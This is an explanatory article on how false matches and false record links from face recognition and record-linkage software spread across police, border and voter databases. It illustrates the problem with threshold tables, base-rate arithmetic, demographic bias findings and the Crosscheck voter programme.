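# How errors compound when AI identity matches travel across linked databases and institutions

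## What an identity match is and how institutions share one

An identity match is a system's output indicating that two samples or records probably belong to the same person. The samples may be photographs, fingerprints or iris scans, and the records may hold only a name and a date of birth. Police forces use matches to identify faces in security footage, border agencies use them to check travellers, and benefit offices use them to find out whether an applicant already has a file. Any match could be wrong, and the institution that acts on it often did not produce it.

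Institutions began to link their databases because separate ones had failed. In the late 1990s, the US Border Patrol several times returned to Mexico a man who was murdering people near American railway lines. There was a warrant for his arrest, but the Border Patrol's fingerprint system held only records of its own apprehensions. The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), from the US homeland security and justice departments and the White House science office, traces today's link between the border and FBI databases to the manhunt for him. Britain's Police National Database also followed a set of murders, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a face search test. An inquiry into the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham in 2002 had recommended a national view of the information local forces held.

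### From a sample to a score

Face recognition software reduces each photograph to a template, a list of numbers that represents the face, and compares the templates rather than the photographs. GAO's *Biometric Identification Technologies* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the same sequence for fingerprints, where the template captures the pattern of raised ridges on the fingertip, and for irises. The comparison produces a similarity score.

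One common score is cosine similarity. The software treats the two lists as vectors, multiplies them number by number, adds the products, and divides the sum by both vectors' lengths. For example, the templates (3, 4) and (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96, while identical templates score 1. Real templates have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

Names need a different measure. A simple one counts the letter changes needed to turn one spelling into the other. "Mohammed" and "Muhammad" differ in two letters out of eight, a similarity of 0.75. "Maria" and "Marta" differ in one out of five, a similarity of 0.80. So two spellings of one person's name can score lower than the names of two different people.

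Whoever runs the system chooses a threshold, and the system reports a match when the similarity score is above it. *A Tale of Two Errors*, by a fingerprint researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the lock on a phone as an example. If the threshold is too low, anyone can open the phone, because it makes false matches, which are matches between two different people. If the threshold is too high, the owner struggles to open it, because it makes missed matches, which are failures to match two samples of the same person.

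The phone performs a one-to-one comparison, or verification, in which someone claims an identity and the software compares a new sample with the one on file. A one-to-many search, or identification, starts without a claimed identity. The software compares one sample, the probe, with a gallery of stored faces, fingerprints or other samples. Each extra person in the gallery is one more possible lookalike, so identification needs a higher threshold than verification for the same protection against a false match, as Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) note in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*.

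Many police searches use no threshold. The software ranks the gallery by score and returns the highest-scoring photographs as a candidate list, which a person then reviews. The FBI's face search always returns between two and 50 photographs, 20 by default. FBI policy treats them as leads and forbids officers to act on them alone. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* that an investigator cannot know beforehand whether the person in the probe is in the gallery. If that person is absent, every candidate is somebody else. DHS, DOJ and OSTP recommend that police use systems with a minimum score, which return nothing when no candidate reaches it.

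Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives figures for the software that British police were then using on the Police National Database. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose picture was in a gallery of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 for people whose picture was not.

| Threshold | Person in the gallery: found | Person in the gallery: missed | Person not in the gallery: search returned a false match |
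|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds another 71 of every 1,000 people who are in the database, but it also produces a false match in 27 of every 1,000 searches for people who are not. Lowering it again to 0.70 finds only eight more people per 1,000, while false matches rise to 326 per 1,000 searches.

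Where to set the threshold on that scale is a policy decision, and British police have disagreed about it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold after learning in September 2024 that false matches were more common for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the higher threshold lasted only until the following month. Both percentages include good and bad leads, so they don't show which threshold served the police better.

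A match score depends on both the algorithm and the pictures being compared, and a score of 0.90 does not mean a 90% chance that two pictures show the same person. The National Physical Laboratory warns that, because scores depend on the algorithm, a threshold for one product means nothing for another. To test the effect of picture quality, Pangelinan and colleagues set a threshold under baseline conditions and then searched with badly degraded versions of the same kind of booking photograph. At that threshold, the searches identified fewer than 2% of the people who were in the gallery. An agency that receives a score from elsewhere can therefore infer very little from it without knowing which product produced it and what picture was used.

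### Likeness, identity and the truth of the file

A match that arrives with a name and a file attached can lead a reader to accept three claims at once: that the samples look alike, that they come from the same person, and that the file on that person is accurate. The software measures only how similar the samples are. Identity is inferred from that similarity, and the file's accuracy depends on whoever filled it in, perhaps years earlier and in another country.

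A similarity score can be misleading about identity whether it is high or low. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers included a pair of identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other in a search, but the scores between them fell within the normal range for two pictures of one person. Children's faces and fingerprints change as they grow, which makes comparisons with their own samples from many years before unreliable.

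A file can contain false information even when the match is correct. When the European Union's fundamental rights agency, FRA, interviewed border and visa officials, about half of them mentioned data entry mistakes in their systems. Such mistakes include misspelt names, uncertain birth dates and fingerprints stored under the wrong person. Suppose a clerk puts Anna's fingerprints into Maria's file, which contains an entry ban. When Anna scans her fingers at the border five years later, the system correctly reports a match, because both sets of prints are hers, but the ban belongs to Maria. Better matching software would not help Anna, because it would only link her to Maria's file more reliably.

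The error in Porcha Woodruff's arrest came at a different point, in the claim that she was the person on a surveillance video. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that police searched with a frame from the video and the software returned an old booking photograph of Woodruff. Officers put an older driver's licence picture of her into a photo line-up, and the victim picked it. Both photographs did show Woodruff. She had been eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, which the victim's description did not mention, and the case was dismissed.

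Robert Williams's wrongful arrest was of the same type but, unusually, the Michigan State Police examiner chose the candidate that the software had ranked ninth of 243 by similarity to the probe. The claim of identity therefore came from a human judgement that departed from the software's ranking.

The difference determines what has to be corrected. Anna needs somebody to remove her prints from Maria's file. Woodruff's booking photograph was accurate, so an agency checking it would have found no error. The match had to be withdrawn, along with everything officials had written down because of it.

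### Who takes part, and how a match travels

The originator is the institution that created a record or match and is answerable for it. A recipient is an institution that receives the record or match and may act on it or pass it on. Each transfer between institutions is called a hop. A vendor supplies the software, and a decision-maker is the official who makes the arrest, refuses the visa or stops the payment.

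The Police National Database has all of them. A force that detains someone contributes a custody photograph. Another force searches the collection, which in late 2025 held about 19 million such images and received some 25,000 face searches a month. A trained operator reviews the candidates and passes a likely one to an investigating officer, who has to look for other evidence before acting because the Home Office classes the results as intelligence, not evidence. The company Cognitec supplied the algorithm, and the Home Office bought it. One match can have two originators, since the force that took the photograph is responsible for the picture and the name on it, while the force that ran the search is responsible for the claim that an unidentified person on video is the person in the photograph. A complaint sent to the wrong force may not be resolved.

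Matches and the records behind them travel in three ways, and the American systems that DHS, DOJ and OSTP describe use every one.

The originator can send a copy, which the recipient keeps. Every four hours the FBI sends records of wanted people to IDENT, the Department of Homeland Security's fingerprint and face database. The FBI's own list identifies people by name, so the FBI sends only the entries that have fingerprints attached, to lower the risk of mistaken identity.

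In a live query, the records stay in their original database. When local police send the FBI the fingerprints of someone they have arrested, the FBI's system also searches IDENT. If IDENT holds a match, it returns a name, birth details, a photograph and a record number. The FBI keeps only the record number, so that it can find the record again.

Finally, one official can tell another about a match. Homeland Security staff who get a match to a wanted person must confirm it with the agency that owns the warrant. A message can also lead to a new database entry. In 2015, police in Glendale, Arizona, had a fingerprint from a threatening letter left at the Super Bowl stadium, and linked databases matched it to a known person. Homeland Security's biometrics office then advised flagging that person in IDENT for any future encounter. Messages are the least structured of these routes, because an official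 may pass on a name and a conclusion but leave out the score, the threshold and the other candidates.

### Four meanings of "compound"

When people say that an identity error compounds, they may mean any of four effects, and each needs its own measure.

*More errors* means that institutions make more separate mistakes as they run more searches and add more hops. If each of *n* steps has a chance *e* of introducing a mistake, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For five steps with a 1% chance each, this is 4.9%. In practice the steps are probably not independent, since later ones often reuse the same photograph.

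*Spread to other records* copies one original mistake to more places. If an originator sends a false match to three recipients and each of them sends it to three more, 13 institutions have it. As it spreads, a false match can also create new false records. When FBI fingerprints match someone already in IDENT from an independent encounter, IDENT adds a new entry with the derogatory information and alerts the agencies that subscribe to updates about that person.

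*Longer survival* means that more time passes between the making of an error and the deletion or correction of its last copy, so it depends on the slowest recipient. If the originator corrects its own record in two weeks but one recipient takes a year, the error lasts a year. Trust in the technology adds to the delay. FRA found that national authorities and experts trust biometric data so much that people have difficulty proving a match wrong.

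*Growing confidence* means that officials or witnesses become surer of a match without any new independent evidence for it. Argueta and colleagues produced the effect in an experiment. Participants studied photographs of a person and then looked at line-ups, some of which replaced that person with the closest lookalike that face recognition could find in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The larger the gallery, the more often participants picked the innocent lookalike and the more confident they were in the mistake, because a larger search finds a closer lookalike. The experiment used only eight target identities, all of them Black men in booking photographs, and nobody had witnessed a crime, so the size of the effect in real cases is uncertain.

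A measure that reduces one of the four can worsen another. Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of different people whom commercial algorithms had scored as similar. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the pairs from the loosest band of thresholds as the same person, and 21% of those from the strictest. These were the hardest pairs in each band, shown in good-quality photographs, and trained examiners would probably do better. The strictest band lets through about a hundredth as many false matches as the loosest, so even though the volunteers accepted two and a half times the share of them, on these figures roughly a fortieth as many errors get past both the software and the reviewer. However, an official who receives one of those errors will be comparing two people who look very alike.

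## False matches and how often searches produce them

A simple formula gives the chance that a search of a large gallery produces a false match. Let *f* be the false match rate, meaning the chance that a comparison between two different people scores above the threshold. The chance that one such comparison correctly gives no match is then 1 − *f*. Suppose a gallery holds *N* records, none of them of the person in the probe. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all *N* correctly give no match is (1 − *f*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one false match is

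1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

NIST's test of one-to-one comparison uses a false match rate of one in a million by default, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. At that rate, a search of 1,000 records has a 0.1% chance of producing a false match. The chance rises to 9.5% with 100,000 records and 63% with a million. A search of the 19 million records in the Police National Database is practically certain to produce at least one.

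To keep false matches to 0.3% of searches, an operator with a gallery of one million would have to raise the threshold until the false match rate was about three in a billion. A gallery of ten million needs a rate ten times lower. Searching several databases at once has the same effect as enlarging the gallery.

The formula holds only if a false match in one comparison doesn't change the chance of a false match in the next, and this isn't true of real faces. A blurred probe has lost some of the detail that distinguishes people, so if it resembles one stranger it may resemble many. Someone whose brother is in the gallery has a risk of a false match far higher than *f*. Galleries also hold several photographs of the same person. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the roughly 180,000 stored images came from only about 116,000 people, and a probe that resembles one picture of a person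 will probably resemble the others.

The average number of false matches per search is *N* × *f*, no matter how they cluster. With a million records and a rate of one in a million, that average is one. If false matches always came in groups of ten, only 10% of searches would return any, instead of the 63% given by the formula, but each of those searches would return ten. The formula therefore tends to overstate the share of searches that return false matches and understate how many each of those searches returns.

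### Why a low error rate can still give many false matches

Suppose police run 10,000 searches, and only 1% of the people they are looking for are in the gallery. The software finds 98% of the people who are there and returns a false match in 0.3% of searches for people who are not. The 100 searches for people in the gallery produce 98 correct matches, and the other 9,900 searches produce about 30 false matches. So about 23% of the 128 matches are wrong.

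The share of matches that are false depends heavily on how many of the people the police search for are in the gallery. If 10% of them were, the same software would return 980 correct matches and 27 false ones, so fewer than 3% of its matches would be wrong. If only 0.1% were, it would return about ten correct matches and 30 false ones, so three-quarters would be wrong. An officer therefore can't judge a match from the software's error rates alone, and also needs to know how likely it was, before the search, that the person would be in the gallery.

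A high success rate can mislead if it covers only searches for people who are in the gallery. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, with no threshold set, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, all for people in the gallery. Without a threshold, it would have returned a wrong candidate in every search for someone who was not in the gallery. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and a search with one "identification".

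A search can also fail to find a person who is in the gallery. Scottish inspectors judged a sizeable portion of the custody photographs taken between 2019 and 2024 unusable for face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* records that Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the Police National Database in 2023–24. The match rate was about 2%, so most of its searches found no match. The people may not have been in the gallery, their stored photographs may have been unusable, or the probes may have been poor, and an empty result looks the same in each case.

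### What the best algorithms achieve

Vendors argue that modern software makes these errors rare, and they have good evidence from NIST, which tests the algorithms that companies submit. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports tests on a main dataset of 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, taken under reasonably controlled conditions, and on three smaller sets of less controlled photographs.

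In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had ranked first in every test on booking photographs in NIST's latest one-to-many evaluation, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It also said that its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. A ranking does not show how often even the best algorithm makes errors.

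ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives error rates for an earlier leader, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. It missed 0.15% of the people who were in the gallery, at a threshold where 0.1% of searches for absent people returned a false match. ID Tech described this as correctly identifying people 99.85% of the time, which leaves out the false matches. In the example of 10,000 searches, these rates would give about 100 correct matches and ten false ones. That is much better than 98 and 30, but one match in 11 would still be wrong. Holding false matches to 0.1% of searches is also demanding, since in a gallery of 12 million it would take a false match rate of about one in 12 billion comparisons.

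Police often search with much worse pictures. Probes for the Police National Database come from security cameras, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media. *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage, reports that police inspectors found some users had uploaded blurred photographs or photographs containing several faces. Even in laboratory tests, a small face in the background of a picture could cause a false recognition.

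Poor pictures cause missed matches, as Pangelinan and colleagues found when they degraded their probe images. Their effect on false matches is harder to predict. Blur can lower every score, so that fewer strangers pass the threshold, but if an operator then lowers the threshold to recover the missed matches, more strangers will pass too. The National Physical Laboratory warns that operators may have to tune the threshold to the quality of their images. NIST's error rates are therefore good evidence about booking and border photographs but weak evidence about doorbell video.

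### Who the Police National Database's software confused

The National Physical Laboratory tested the database's Cognitec software with photographs of 401 volunteers, aged 12 to 76, from acting agencies and the police cadets. The Metropolitan Police had collected the photographs in 2022. The laboratory mixed the volunteers' reference photographs with custody images, about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. To simulate a search for someone not in this gallery, it removed the volunteer's own photograph. The search images were custody-style pictures, phone and camera photographs, and selfies. All were in focus and showed the whole face, so the test was easier than a search from security footage.

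The 2.7% of searches for absent people that returned a false match at a threshold of 0.80 is an average of very different rates.

| Person in the probe | False match at 0.85 | False match at 0.80 | False match at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
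| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |

The test included only 60 Black women, so the 9.9% is uncertain. Based on its standard error, the true rate is between about 5% and 15%. Even 5% is far above the rate for White women. The rate at 0.80 also varied with age. It was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

Raising the threshold reduced false matches for every group, but it also widened the relative gap between groups. At 0.70, searches for Black women returned false matches about five times as often as searches for White women. At 0.80, they returned them roughly a hundred times as often, although the rate for Black women had dropped from 72% to 10%. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software missed some groups more often than others. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the gallery, 91% of the White volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers.

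A false match harms the person in the gallery whose photograph comes up, who is usually of the same sex and ethnic group as the person in the probe. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if the probes followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. White men would make up 69% of the probes but 29% of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men would make up 7% of the probes and 27% of the false candidates, and Black women would make up 1% of the probes and 9% of the false candidates. The test gallery held equal numbers from each group, which a gallery of real arrests would not, so the actual shares will differ.

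The test gallery was also less than a hundredth of the size of the real one. If every comparison were independent and equally likely to produce a false match, a rate of 2.7% with 180,000 images would become 94% with 19 million. Real searches show that this is too high. The Home Office said that at the setting police used, the software found over 99% of the people who were in the gallery, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. Yet only 56% of police searches returned any possible match before chiefs briefly raised the threshold. Clustered errors and poor probe images probably explain much of the difference. The true rate on the full database could still be well above 2.7%, but the laboratory's test cannot show how far above.

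### The official response

The Home Office accepted that the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It relied on existing human checks to catch these errors and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The police reissued their guidance to operators. The department had also bought a replacement algorithm from IDEMIA. The National Physical Laboratory's *Idemia NPL Equitability Report* (2025) describes a test of that algorithm on the same Metropolitan Police dataset. According to the Home Office, the algorithm can run at settings that combine high accuracy with no significant difference between demographic groups.

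"No significant difference" means only that any difference was too small for the test to distinguish from chance. The old software showed no significant difference in false matches at 0.85, even though searches for Black women returned a false match 1.2% of the time and searches for White people almost never did. A police force running thousands of searches a month would see differences that a test with 401 volunteers could not detect.

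Cognitec defended its software by saying the police were using an old version. The database ran version 5.5 when the current one was 5.9, and the company said its upgrades had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. If so, the vendors' claims about their best algorithms and the laboratory's results can both be right, because a NIST ranking applies to the version a company submitted, and a police force may keep using an older one for years.

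The Home Office had earlier warnings. The 2021 upgrade of the database's software increased correct matches sevenfold, but Wilding and Boffey report that the department's own tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men and that performance varied between racial groups. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, heard about the bias only in late 2025, which its deputy commissioner called disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, said police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

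According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. That month the government promised new laws and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

### Live searches where few targets are present

Police have had better results with live face recognition, in which a camera compares passers-by with a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police's system raised 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were false. The alerts led to 962 arrests. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%, which implies that the cameras scanned roughly 3.3 million faces.

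These figures are strong evidence that false alerts can be rare, even as a share of all alerts. But checking faces against a watchlist of a few thousand people is easier than searching the 19 million photographs in the Police National Database, because there are far fewer chances of a false match. The figures also leave out people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert. One force's results also can't be assumed to apply to another. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (ICO, 2026) reports that Essex Police paused live face recognition after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks.

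Face recognition has had worse results in private use. US regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using it in stores for five years after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. One of the people searched was an 11-year-old girl. The regulators noted higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

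A trial on London's railways had about the same false alert rate as the Metropolitan Police. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the cameras scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match, but police made no arrests directly from the technology. At the Metropolitan Police's rate of arrests per face, scanning half a million faces would have led to about 140 arrests. There may have been few wanted people to find, which a low false alert rate could not change, or the system may have missed them.

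Immigration officials met the same difficulty at Holyhead, the Welsh port where ferries from Dublin arrive. In November 2025, cameras there scanned about 7,500 faces against watchlists of up to 4,868 people. The system raised no false alerts, and officers stopped two people, one of whom they arrested or dealt with in some other way, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. In the first three days, which covered ten sailings, the system scanned 2,038 faces and raised no alerts, according to the Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026).

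The organisers had aimed for a false alert rate of 0.1%, or seven to eight false alerts among 7,500 faces. Seeing none is good evidence that the system beat the target, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. With a true rate of 0.04%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no false alerts. That rate would typically produce three false alerts among 7,500 faces, more than the two people whom officers correctly stopped, and 400 a year at a port with a million annual passengers.

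Immigration Enforcement and Border Force returned in February 2026 with a longer watchlist of 6,535 suspected immigration offenders. Over three days they scanned thousands more passengers and found no matches, according to The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches*. McConvey (2026) reports in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* that in October the government set rules for wider use of the technology in immigration enforcement, including accuracy thresholds and safeguards for watchlists.

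The February result could mean either that nobody on the watchlist took the ferry or that somebody did and the cameras missed them. Officials could test for missed matches by adding staff photographs to the watchlist and sending those staff past the cameras with the passengers.

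## False links between records

A false link is a stored join between records of different people. The clerk who put Anna's fingerprints into Maria's file created one. False links often start as false matches, but a false match can be over in a minute, as when a camera raises an alert and an officer checks the traveller's passport and lets them through. If a system saves the match as a join between two files, everyone who later opens either file sees the contents of both.

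Institutions create these joins through record linkage, which means deciding which records in one or more databases describe the same person. Many databases have no identity number in common, so software compares names, birth dates and addresses. Different people can have the same details, and a person's details can change or be misspelled.

### How software weighs two records

Much of today's linkage software uses a model that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. *FlexRL* (Robach, van de Wiel and Hof, 2026) describes it alongside newer alternatives. The model needs two probabilities for each detail in the records. The first, *m*, is the chance that the detail agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move house and clerks make typing errors. The second, *u*, is the chance that the detail agrees when the records belong to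 different people.

The software multiplies the odds that the records belong to one person by *m*/*u* when a detail agrees and by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*) when it disagrees. Programmers usually take logarithms, called weights, and add them, which gives the same result.

Suppose a benefit office compares an application with ten million files, one of which is the applicant's. Before anyone looks at the details, each file has about a one in ten million chance of being the right one. One file has the same surname and birth date as the application but a different postcode.

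| Detail | Result | *m* | *u* | Odds multiplied by | Weight (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | +6.6 |
| Birth date | Agrees | 0.97 | 0.00005 | 19,400 | +14.2 |
| Postcode | Disagrees | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.2 | −2.3 |

Together the three details multiply the odds by about 369,000, but the odds started so low that they reach only 0.037 to 1, a probability of about 4% that the records belong to the same person. 27 of every 28 pairs like this one would belong to two different people. If the postcode had also agreed, the probability would have been over 99%.

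Fellegi and Sunter proposed two cut-offs. The software links pairs whose total weight is above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends the rest to a clerk. An office that links above 99% and rejects below 1% would send the 4% pair to a clerk, who could ask the applicant for a previous address. Review takes staff time, so an office may be tempted to use a single cut-off instead. Robach and colleagues compared linkage packages at a single default cut-off of 50%. At that setting, the database stores links that are barely more likely to be true than false alongside links that are almost certain, and later users can't tell them apart unless they also receive each link's score.

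Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the details agree or disagree independently of one another. Twins who live together share a surname, a birth date and a postcode, so with the figures above the model would give a probability of over 99% that they are the same person.

### Strangers with the same name and birth date

The value of 0.00005 for birth dates is one in 20,000, and there are about 20,000 days in 55 years. Two particular strangers are very unlikely to share a birth date, but a large database contains many pairs of strangers. Among 200 people with the same full name there are 19,900 pairs, and on average about one pair will share a birth date by chance. Among 2,000 such people, about 100 pairs will.

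*One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) studied these coincidences in the records of the 2012 US presidential election. About three million pairs of vote records had the same first name, last name and birth date, which could look like evidence that millions of people had voted twice. The researchers first removed unreliable data. For example, 14% of the records gave a birthday on the first of a month, because officials sometimes enter that date when they don't know the real one. This left 763,133 pairs.

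They then estimated how many of those pairs were coincidences. For each combination of name and birth year, they counted the pairs with the same birthday and subtracted the number expected by chance. Suppose 146 voters called Michael Brown were born in 1970. They form 10,585 pairs, and if birthdays were spread evenly over 365 days, 29 of those pairs would share a birthday. If the records contained 32 such pairs, subtracting 29 would leave about three possible double votes.

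Birthdays are not spread evenly among people who share a first name. Women named June are often born in June, and many Josefinas are born on 19 March, the name's feast day. First names also go in and out of fashion, so people who share one tend to be of similar age. An older method that ignored these patterns put the number of double votes in the same records at about 200,000. Goel and colleagues put it at about 22,000, so 97% of the matching pairs were two different people. These patterns are also a problem for the Fellegi–Sunter model, which in its usual form treats a shared first name and a shared birth date as independent evidence, even though the first makes the second more likely.

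Even the remaining double votes, about one in every 4,000 votes cast, may be mostly clerical errors. Charles Jeter, who later became a state representative in North Carolina, was recorded as voting in both North and South Carolina in 2004 because his mother mistakenly signed the South Carolina poll book beside his old registration. His two registrations were correctly linked, but one of them showed a vote he hadn't cast. Goel and colleagues checked poll books in Philadelphia and found that about 1% of registrations with no vote in the book had one in the electronic file. A nationwide error rate of 1.3% would be enough to explain nearly all of the apparent double votes.

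### Crosscheck

American states used this kind of comparison to clean their voter rolls. The Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck Program, which the Kansas secretary of state's office started in 2005, collected registrations from participating states. It sent each state a list of its voters who had the same first name, last name and birth date as someone registered in another participating state. In 2012 it handled more than 45 million records and flagged over a million.

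Goel and colleagues obtained the 100,140 pairs that Crosscheck had sent to Iowa before the 2012 election. Iowa also told them whether the last four digits of the two Social Security numbers in each pair matched. Only one pair of strangers in 10,000 would share those digits by chance, so a match is good evidence that a link is true. In 65% of the pairs, at least one state had no digits on file, and an official would have had no easy way to check the link. The digits matched in 25,987 of the 34,900 pairs where both states had them, so about a quarter of these links were false.

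That list is useful for finding out-of-date registrations, but it was almost worthless for finding fraud. In 1,483 of the pairs, both registrations were used to vote, and only seven of those pairs had matching digits. The same rule was therefore right 74% of the time about duplicate registrations and 0.5% of the time about double votes. The rates differ because people often move and leave an old registration behind, but very rarely vote twice.

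Even a correct link could keep someone from voting. Indiana told local officials to cancel a registration if it matched one in another state on name and birth date and had the earlier registration date. But the earlier registration isn't always the abandoned one, because a voter who moves to another state and then moves back may keep using it. Among the Iowa pairs with matching digits, 2,542 people had voted only with the earlier registration, compared with the seven who appeared to have voted twice. Goel and colleagues concluded that cancelling the earlier registration could impede more than 300 legitimate votes for each double vote prevented.

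All of those 300 votes come from true links, where the mistake was to cancel the wrong registration. False links would add more, because in the pairs whose digits did not agree, the earlier registration belonged to a different person, and up to 3,154 of those people had voted. Counting their votes raises the ratio to roughly 800 to one. Neither ratio is precise, because both depend on only seven double votes. The 2014 data give about 220 to one for the true links alone. But even if double voting were ten times as common, the rule would still have impeded far more legitimate votes than the double votes it prevented.

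The American Civil Liberties Union of Kansas sued over how the state had managed Crosscheck. Under a settlement in December 2019, Kansas suspended the programme indefinitely, according to *Advancement on Security Applications of Private Intersection Sum Protocol* (2023), a paper on ways to compare databases without revealing their contents.

### How one false link merges two people's files

Crosscheck compared records two at a time. Many systems also group all the records they attribute to one person into a cluster. If record A is linked to B, and B to C, the system puts all three in the same cluster, even if A and C have little in common.

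An incomplete record can easily join two strangers. Suppose one record is for Maria Lopez of Leeds and another is for Marta Lopez of Bristol, both born on 4 May 1980. The software compares the two records and rejects the match because the first names and cities differ. A third record, from a hospital, contains only "M. Lopez, 4 May 1980". It is compatible with both of the other records, so the software links it to each of them, which puts both women in the same file.

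The damage from a false link depends on how many records were on each side. If Maria had ten records and Marta had ten, one false link creates 100 false pairs, because each of Maria's records now appears to describe the same person as each of Marta's. Larger clusters are also more likely to contain an error. If errors are independent and each link is 99% reliable, the chance that all 19 links holding together a cluster of 20 records are correct is 0.99¹⁹, or about 83%. For a cluster of 100 records, held together by 99 links, it is about 37%.

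One defence is to let each record link to at most one record in the other database. That would have stopped the hospital record from joining both women, though it might still have been linked to the wrong woman. The rule works only if neither database contains duplicates, and police and benefit databases often hold several records of the same person. Another defence is to require several links between two groups of records before merging them, so that a single false link cannot cause a merge.

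Splitting a merged file is harder than creating it. Software can merge two files based on one sufficiently strong link, but to split them, somebody has to decide which woman each address, payment and conviction belongs to. There are 524,287 ways to divide 20 records into two groups. If the system kept the original records and a log of the links between them, staff can delete the bad link and most of the records will return to the correct files. If it combined them into a single "best" record and discarded the rest, the information needed to separate them may be gone.

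The problem also grows with time. A merged file contains two first names and two sets of addresses, so new records of either woman will match it. Those records were never in separate files, so the official who splits the cluster will have to decide which woman each one belongs to. Even after a successful split, the hospital record still resembles the records of both women, so the software may link them again the next time it runs unless staff have stored an instruction to keep them apart.

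### Estimating how many links are false

An agency usually can't count its false links, because it would need to know who everybody is. Researchers can count them using surveys that gave each participant an identity number. Robach and colleagues used the 2012 and 2014 waves of an Italian household survey. In the region of Emilia-Romagna, the waves covered 1,479 and 1,524 people, and 898 people took part in both. The researchers hid the identity numbers and had several software packages link the records by birth year, sex, region of birth, marital status and occupation.

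| Method | Links made | Share of links that were false | Share of the 898 people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement on every detail | 4,204 | 83% | 79% |
| fastLink | 1,317 | 65% | 52% |
| FlexRL | 400 | 26% | 33% |
| BRL | 182 | 13% | 18% |
| diyar | 20 | 0% | 2% |

Requiring exact agreement produced the most false links in the table, because many Italians share all five details. It also missed a fifth of the people, whose details had changed or contained errors. These details identify people much less precisely than the full names and birth dates that border agencies hold, so the percentages do not apply directly to those agencies' records, though the trade-off between false and missed links would remain.

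The share of FlexRL's links that were false rose from 26% to 57% when the researchers linked the surveys for the whole of Italy, with about 20,000 records in each. Each person had many more potential lookalikes, just as a probe does in a larger gallery. Comparing only records from the same region brought the share down to 31%. With the larger files, the share changed less for the other methods that could process them, but most of their links had already been false.

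Without identity numbers, an agency can try to estimate its false discovery rate, the share of its links that are false. One way is to use the probability its software gives that each link is correct. If the software makes three links with probabilities of 99%, 90% and 60%, the expected number of false links is 0.01 + 0.10 + 0.40, or about half a link among the three. This works only if the probabilities are right, and they are often too high.

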